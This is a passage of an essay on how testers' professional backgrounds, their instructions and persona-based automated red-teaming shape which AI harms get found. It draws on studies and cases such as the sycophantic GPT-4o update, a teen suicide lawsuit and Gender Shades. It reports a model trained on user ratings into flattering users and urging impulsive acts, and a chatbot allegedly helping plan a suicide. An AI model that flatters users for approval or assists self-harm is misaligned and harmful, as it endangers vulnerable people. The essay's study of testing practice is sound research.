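In the invented example, a newcomer helps only by making different mistakes from the rest of the team. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, examined whether people who build AI systems make different mistakes from one another. They asked each of about 400 machine-learning engineers to write a program that predicts people's mathematics scores from the sort of personal details found on a job application. Most of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp, and the rest were freelancers.

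Each engineer's program then made predictions for 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew. To check for discrimination, the researchers also entered applicants who were identical except for gender. They found no evidence that women or engineers from minorities wrote less biased programs. (Only about 5% of the engineers were black or Latino, so a difference for those groups would have been hard to detect.)

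But the engineers tended to make the same errors as people like them, especially among men. Averaging two men's predictions therefore cancelled out less error than averaging a man's and a woman's. Adding a woman to a team of men would have improved its predictions, even though the women were no better than the men at avoiding bias.

This supports hiring a wider range of people, even if no group has better values than another. But the experiment differs considerably from AI testing, because errors in predicted scores can cancel out, while a harm that nobody looks for stays hidden. The participants were also all engineers, so the experiment can't show whether engineers share mistakes that sociologists or nurses would avoid.

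The best evidence comparing people by degree subject comes from software inspection, in which people read a document and look for defects before anyone writes the code. Carver, Nagappan and Page (2008), in *The Impact of Educational Background on the Effectiveness of Requirements Inspections*, had more than 70 professionals at Microsoft inspect a requirements document, which states what a planned program must do. Those with degrees unrelated to computer science found significantly more defects than those with computer science degrees. Experience writing requirements also helped, but having a master's degree or doctorate made no significant difference, nor did previous industry experience.

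Albayrak and Carver (2014), in *Investigation of individual factors impacting the effectiveness of requirements inspections*, repeated the experiment with 69 developers at three companies in Turkey. Those with degrees related to software engineering again did worse. The developers' company, experience and knowledge of English also affected the results.

I find this the most interesting evidence for the last step of the critics' argument, because it compares people by what they studied and the outsiders did better. The result recurred in another country, so a quirk of Microsoft's recruitment is a less likely explanation. The two studies aren't fully independent, though, since Carver worked on both and the second reused materials from the first.

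The degrees were also not randomly assigned. A software company may hire a history graduate only if she is unusually good at something else, such as close reading, so her advantage could come from selection rather than from her lack of technical training. The effect of English proficiency in Turkey suggests that reading skill matters in this task.

It's also unclear how far the result applies to AI harms. Finding more defects is different from finding defects that other people miss, and most defects in a requirements document have nothing to do with social harm. But to notice a missing requirement, an inspector has to imagine what users will need, and a tester has to do something similar to notice that nobody has tested for a harm.

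Differences between groups shouldn't dominate hiring decisions in any case. Carver (2003) notes in *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections* that inspectors' performance varies widely even when they use the same technique. A company choosing between two candidates would probably learn more by giving each a trial inspection than by looking at their degrees.

### Clinicians and speakers of other languages

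Outside expertise seems likely to help in medicine, since a computer scientist may not know that an answer about drug doses is dangerous. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) describes a workshop at which 46 people tested models in 12 small groups. The organisers write that clinicians can identify weaknesses that developers without clinical expertise may not recognise. This is plausible, but every group included at least one clinical expert, so the workshop couldn't show what developers alone would have missed.

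The organisers also changed the usual task. They assumed that clinicians using a model at work would not be trying to make it do harm, so they asked participants to look for failures in realistic healthcare situations. Engineers given the same instructions might also have found problems that arise in ordinary use. Without groups of engineers for comparison, the effect of using clinicians as testers cannot be separated from the effect of changing the task.

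Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, ran a larger exercise with 80 clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals. They tried 376 prompts on four versions of ChatGPT and classed 20% of the 1,504 responses as inappropriate. About half of the inappropriate responses contained factual errors, and a third were biased. The researchers broke the results down by model and by medical task, but not by the prompt writer's background.

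Six medically trained reviewers looked at the responses again. One noticed that a model inventing personal histories for fictitious patients had given a white patient a supportive family and a job as a teacher, and a black patient a divorce, strained family relationships and a love of basketball.

An engineer who compared the two histories would probably have seen that difference without medical training, but might never have thought to ask a chatbot to write a patient's notes. If clinicians help mainly by knowing what doctors would ask a model to do, a company could get much of the benefit by having clinicians write the instructions and other people do the testing. Clinicians would need to rate the responses for other medical failures, because a wrong treatment plan can look reasonable to anyone else.

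Language is a simpler case, as the interviewee who compared a model's English and Chinese answers found. Machine translation helps testers check answers in languages they can't read, but it may lose the tone that made an answer offensive.

Neither the medical exercises nor the Singapore challenge compared specialists or local testers with other people who had the same model and instructions. *STAR* made this comparison for members of the groups under attack and found no clear advantage in success rates. A similar experiment with clinicians might well give a different result, because medical knowledge is harder to pick up from everyday life than common racial stereotypes.

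### Who writes the instructions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a red team's membership and instructions among the factors that can strongly affect which risks it covers. *STAR* showed how widely exercises can differ. It compared its testers' conversations with those from Anthropic's 2022 exercise and the 2023 contest at DEF CON, and with real conversations that users of a commercial model had flagged for the model's undesirable behaviour.

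Software sorted up to 4,000 conversations from each source into 20 groups by similarity, and reviewers then named the groups. Adding related groups together gives these shares of each source's conversations:

| Topic | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and help with malicious acts | 36% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Personal data and passwords | 3% | 25% | under 1% | 3% |
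| Sexism, racism and hatred of particular groups | 15% | 7% | 51% | 6% |
| Advice and recommendations | under 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Images and software | under 1% | under 1% | 0% | 13% |

Each exercise focused on different topics, and none resembled what users complained about. In *STAR*, half of the conversations were about prejudice because the instructions asked for it. Anthropic mostly let its testers choose their own topics, and more than a third of their conversations were about crime or malicious acts. The researchers conclude that open-ended instructions don't lead to broader coverage.

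Counting the DEF CON contest as open-ended too is questionable. Privacy was one of the subjects the organisers set, so they may have caused the concentration on personal data themselves. The three exercises also differed in their testers, models and years. The instructions probably explain much of the pattern, but this comparison can't prove it.

Flagged conversations are also a poor measure of harm. Users flag what annoys them, including refusals to answer, and someone who wanted instructions for making a poison is unlikely to complain about receiving them. Some of the mismatch is technical, since testers in *STAR* couldn't upload documents and many real users can. But bad advice can do serious damage without any attacker, and testers in all three exercises paid little attention to advice of any kind.

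Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, isolated the effect of the instructions by using the same tester every time. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. The instructions in these ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some did not define what counted as harmful, while others listed categories with criteria for each.

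The experiment began with instructions that five organisations had written for human testers. A language model rewrote these for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. The same model then acted as the tester, using all 45 versions against five models, and a different model judged the answers. Of 22,500 trials, 20,812 gave usable results.

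Feffer and colleagues estimate that changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, while changing the model under test shifted them by a factor of 1.31. From the overall success rate of about 17%, the first change would raise the rate to about 20% and the second to about 21%. On this estimate, the kind of harm a company asks its testers to look for affects the success rate nearly as much as the model they test.

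Both effects are modest, however, and the comparison between them is shaky because the researchers estimated the first from only three kinds of harm and the second from only five models. A different selection could have made either estimate larger.

The success rates also differed by harm, averaging roughly 20% for psychological harm, 18% for loss of autonomy and 13% for physical harm. A company that named only physical harm in its instructions would have overlooked the areas where these models failed most often. It might still have been right to put physical harm first, since the success rate counts a hurtful remark and instructions for a poison equally.

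Wording mattered as well as subject. Instructions with examples of harmful behaviour had a success rate of 22%, compared with 14% for those without. Instructions with explicit definitions of harm had a success rate of 15%, compared with 19% for those without. If this held for people, a company that gave its testers a careful harm taxonomy might find fewer failures. But organisations differed in whether their instructions included examples or definitions, so something else about the texts may have caused the differences.

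No people took part in the experiment, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that simulations are no substitute for research with human testers, who may ignore or misunderstand their instructions. Cowgill and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave some of the engineers in their experiment a plain-language guide to correcting a flaw in the training data. Most of the engineers who received the guide did not follow its advice, but those who understood it reduced the bias in their predictions.

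Instructions can also hide differences between testers. *STAR* warns that experts may struggle to use their expertise under instructions as detailed as its own, and suggests giving them such instructions as a starting point instead. A sociologist and an engineer might test in similar ways when working from a list, as the crisis specialist and the social media testers in *Organization Matters* did, but very differently if a manager asked them to look for anything that could hurt the public.

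Feffer and colleagues describe coverage as "largely a design decision, not a discovery", which fits the idea that professional culture matters most among the people who choose what to test for. But neither they nor the other researchers compared instructions written by people from different professions. An engineer and a sociologist at the same company, enforcing the same policy, might write nearly identical instructions.

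A better experiment would vary the professional field of the instruction writers, testers and raters. Engineers and sociologists would each write instructions for testing the same model. Testers from both fields would work from both sets, and raters from both fields would judge every output without knowing who had produced it. Researchers could then compare the eight combinations of writer, tester and rater to see which role made the most difference. Software researchers have run controlled experiments of this general kind since at least 1995, when *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, by Porter, Votta and Basili, reported one comparing ways of looking for faults.

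### Software that imitates different testers

Recruiting many kinds of people is expensive, so some researchers have a language model imitate them instead. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) gave an automated red-teaming system personas, which were short descriptions of imaginary expert attackers and ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor. The researchers then compared the results with those of the same system without personas.

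Across six models, the original system, which used no persona, succeeded 15.3% of the time. Expert personas that the software generated as it ran raised this to 22.3%, while ordinary-user personas generated the same way raised it only to 16.0%. Two ordinary-user personas that the researchers wrote did slightly worse than no persona. An abstract for an earlier version, also called *PersonaTeaming*, reported improvements of up to 144%. In the later results, the best persona improved the average success rate by 68%.

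The made-up ordinary users produced the most varied prompts, but the study measured variety by how few words the prompts shared, and differently worded prompts can expose the same failure. All the prompts also began as entries in HarmBench, so the personas could find new ways to elicit the harms it lists but weren't used to look for harms it omits.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the personas fall far short of real expertise and experience, and that some are stereotypes. This fits Rastogi and colleagues' poor results with simulated raters. A company that relied on a simulated immigrant might be testing its chatbot against a stereotype generated by another model.

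Personas may be more useful as an aid to human testers. Deng and colleagues asked 11 people who test generative AI for a living to write their own personas. All of them found some of the prompts the software produced from their descriptions surprising, and said they wouldn't have thought to go in those directions.

Ten of the 11 based at least one persona on themselves. They tended to hold back when writing as themselves and went further with invented characters. One explained, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." The same reluctance may also have affected the results of *STAR*. A tester told to get a model to express hatred of her own group may know the prejudices better than anyone else on the team but be less willing to use them, and the success rates would then not show her advantage.

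## Cases in which testing missed a harm

Unlike the experiments on raters and testers, three well-documented failures involved a company deciding whether to release a product. Professional culture is only one possible explanation for the missing test in each case. Others are commercial pressure, trust in user ratings, and the novelty of the harm.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the chatbot became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

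The fault came from training. OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that score well. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

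Before release, OpenAI checked the update in four ways:

- automated tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, and of the model's personality
- safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users, but also for answers about suicide and health
- "vibe checks", in which experienced model designers talked to the model and judged how it behaved
- a trial with a small number of users, known as an A/B test

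No release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but the automated tests and the user trial looked good. OpenAI released the model based on the user trial and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

People at OpenAI had already recognised sycophancy as a harm, so novelty is a poor explanation for the missing test. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's published rules for its models already discouraged it. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work hadn't become part of the release process. Nobody had turned the concern about sycophancy into a test that could stop a launch. The way people used ChatGPT was newer, however. OpenAI said that users had begun to rely on it for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a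 year earlier.

Trust in user ratings explains more. The ratings helped train the fault into the model and then helped hide it, because people who enjoy flattery will probably approve of it in a trial too. The trial was therefore a weak check on this kind of training. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

That trust could itself be part of engineers' professional culture. On the day OpenAI published its longer account, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks (Willison, 2025). According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, this happens because odd models are common, testers can talk themselves into thinking that one is good or bad, and relying on such impressions "feels risky". Birhane and colleagues found a similar regard for quantitative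 evidence in machine-learning papers.

But the people whose impressions were overruled were model designers, so technical work hadn't stopped them from sensing the problem. Many businesses not run by engineers also rely on what customers prefer in trials. Commercial pressure is also hard to rule out, since pleasing users is good for business. OpenAI doesn't mention revenue or competitors in either of its two accounts, but a company explaining its own mistake would probably rather admit to misreading data than to chasing growth.

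Within days of the withdrawal, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with a model's personality or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. The speed of this change fits the view that publicity leads companies to test for a harm.

### Emotional dependence and self-harm

OpenAI took longer to add tests for emotional dependence. It announced them on 27 October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, along with tests for mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania. Its standard testing already covered suicide and self-harm. Before that announcement, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, had sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death.

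The lawsuit suggests that OpenAI may have tested GPT-4o for self-harm risks in a way that missed failures in longer conversations. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, reports that GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single question and answer, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in conversations with several turns. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally tested the model almost entirely with single prompts. That is plausible, though the later conversations may also have contained harder requests.

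The complaint quotes a post from the day the Raines sued, in which OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The dataset builders whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, most of them academics, also relied on single-prompt tests, so commercial pressure isn't needed to explain the use of such tests.

The family's lawyers nevertheless put most of the blame on commercial pressure. They allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made proper safety testing impossible by bringing forward GPT-4o's 2024 launch to compete with Google (Los Angeles Times, 2025). A complaint in another case, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleges that the company compressed months of safety testing into a week. If this is true, a team of psychologists might have missed the problem too, because testing long conversations takes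 time.

The Raines' lawyers also allege that OpenAI loosened its rules to keep users talking. Its 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. The May 2024 rules required it to give distressed users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources and not end the conversation. The lawyers describe the old rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the text they quote covers only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. Refusing to talk to a suicidal person could also do harm, so the change isn't clear evidence that OpenAI put engagement first.

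OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its court answer that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. OpenAI also said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted his chats selectively. These points bear on what caused his death but don't settle whether the testing was adequate, since a chatbot can recommend help many times and still give a dangerous answer later in the same conversation.

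Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. The eight states accuse the company of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. A California court had already grouped many of the private cases into one proceeding. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment until the facts emerged in court (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026).

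OpenAI consulted more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners on the changes it announced in October 2025. They wrote ideal answers, rated the models' responses and advised on the company's approach. But OpenAI says that it first defines the problem and starts to measure it, and that outside experts then review the definitions, much as in its red teaming. It also says that the clinicians "validated" its areas of focus, which suggests that they had more influence on how it measured these harms than on which ones it chose.

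An automatic grader then checked how often the models' answers stayed within OpenAI's policies on difficult conversations. OpenAI published these results for the versions of GPT-5 from August and October:

| Test | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 51% | 98% |
| Mental health (new test) | 27% | 93% |
| Self-harm intent (existing test) | 87% | 93% |

The August model did far worse on the two harms that standard testing had not covered, as we would expect if developers mainly fix what they measure. But each test used different conversations, so the conversations for those two harms may have been harder. OpenAI had used its written guides to ideal behaviour both to train the model and to track its performance. On emotional reliance, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers than from GPT-4o, while the automatic grader recorded about 95% fewer failures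 in October than in August. The two comparisons use different older models, so they show only roughly how far the grader and the clinicians disagreed.

The clinicians also sometimes disagreed with one another. They gave the same verdict on whether an answer was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

User ratings were unlikely to reveal emotional dependence. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. A trial with 10,000 users would include about 15 such people, who might well rate the chatbot highly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.15% of them would be 750,000 people.

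Professional culture may have contributed. A psychologist might be quicker than an engineer to think of attachment as developing over weeks, and so to doubt a test that ends after one answer. But health researchers don't necessarily start by testing long conversations. A RAND Corporation study, reported by Fortune (2025) on the day the Raines sued, examined how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answered questions about suicide and found that all three needed "further refinement".

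The delay is hard to blame on engineers failing to think of the harm, because OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance by May 2025 but didn't add it to its standard testing until October. Its engineers may have considered the subject unsuitable for a release test, which would support the cultural explanation. They may also have lacked a reliable measure, or managers may have had other priorities. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which of these explains the delay. In February 2026, it announced new evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health.

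### Gender Shades

An older case allows a rough comparison between companies that critics had named in public and companies that they hadn't. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified people in photographs as male or female. They collected pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type. These were the error rates:

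| Software | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

It isn't known how the companies tested the software before release. Their documentation gave no results on existing benchmarks for this task. Even if they had used one, it might not have revealed the problem. In Adience, a benchmark for classifying gender and age, 86% of the people had lighter skin and only about 7% were darker-skinned women. If Microsoft's software had made errors at the same rates on Adience, its overall accuracy would have been about 97%. A tester who looked only at that figure would have had little reason to suspect that the software misclassified one in five darker-skinned women.

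The general problem was known before 2018. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2012 study that found face recognition systems were less accurate for women, black people and young adults, and a 2015 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that found gender classifiers did worse on women's faces. They went further by looking at skin type and gender together, which revealed much larger gaps than looking at either separately.

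Commercial pressure doesn't explain the omission well, because the fault made the product worse. Overall accuracy improved when the companies later reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. But customers may not have asked about skin type, and a company in a hurry may not look for faults that its customers haven't noticed. User ratings played no obvious part.

Professional culture is a better explanation here than in the chatbot cases. Technical training could easily encourage people to trust one overall score, and that habit would make an unbalanced benchmark look adequate. But Buolamwini and Gebru are computer scientists, and Gebru worked for Microsoft's research division at the time. They also used ordinary engineering methods, building a better benchmark and breaking the results down by group. Both are black women, and their personal experience may have mattered more than anything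 they had studied. Cech's story about the all-white laboratory has the same ambiguity.

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the three companies their results in December 2017, and all three had released new versions by August 2018. On the same photographs, the new versions' error rates for darker-skinned women were 18 to 30 percentage points lower. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study hadn't tested, misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women that month. Nobody had tested their software on these photographs before, so it may also have improved. Still, the five companies presumably hired people with similar training, and the three that had faced public criticism did better on average.

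Even after error rates fell, police could use face recognition for unjustified surveillance. IBM left the market in June 2020, amid protests for racial equality in the United States, and Microsoft and Amazon stopped selling the technology to police for a time. The companies had fixed the measurable defect within months but took more than two years to restrict police use. That fits the idea that engineers accept responsibility for social harms when they can treat them as faults in a model, but it is weak evidence because executives usually decide whom a company sells to.

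### Harms that testers caught

All three cases are known because testing failed, so they can't show how often it fails. Suppose one company's testers catch 95 of 100 social harms before release, and another's catch 5 of 10. The public sees five failures at each company and can't tell that the first has much better testers. Incident databases have the same limitation.

To judge engineers fairly, we would also need cases in which technically trained testers found a social harm and the company delayed the product until it had dealt with it. Clear public examples are hard to find. The designers who thought the GPT-4o update felt wrong come closest, but they hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update anyway. NIST's evaluators measured the gap in accuracy between men's and women's faces three years before *Gender Shades*, but they were comparing companies' algorithms,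 not deciding whether to release them.

The shortage of examples is only weak evidence that such catches are rare, because a company that corrects a biased model before launch has little to gain from announcing that the model was biased. The lawsuits against OpenAI may provide better evidence, since US courts can require companies to hand over internal documents. These could show who proposed testing for emotional dependence before October 2025, what they had studied, and why the company didn't adopt the test sooner.
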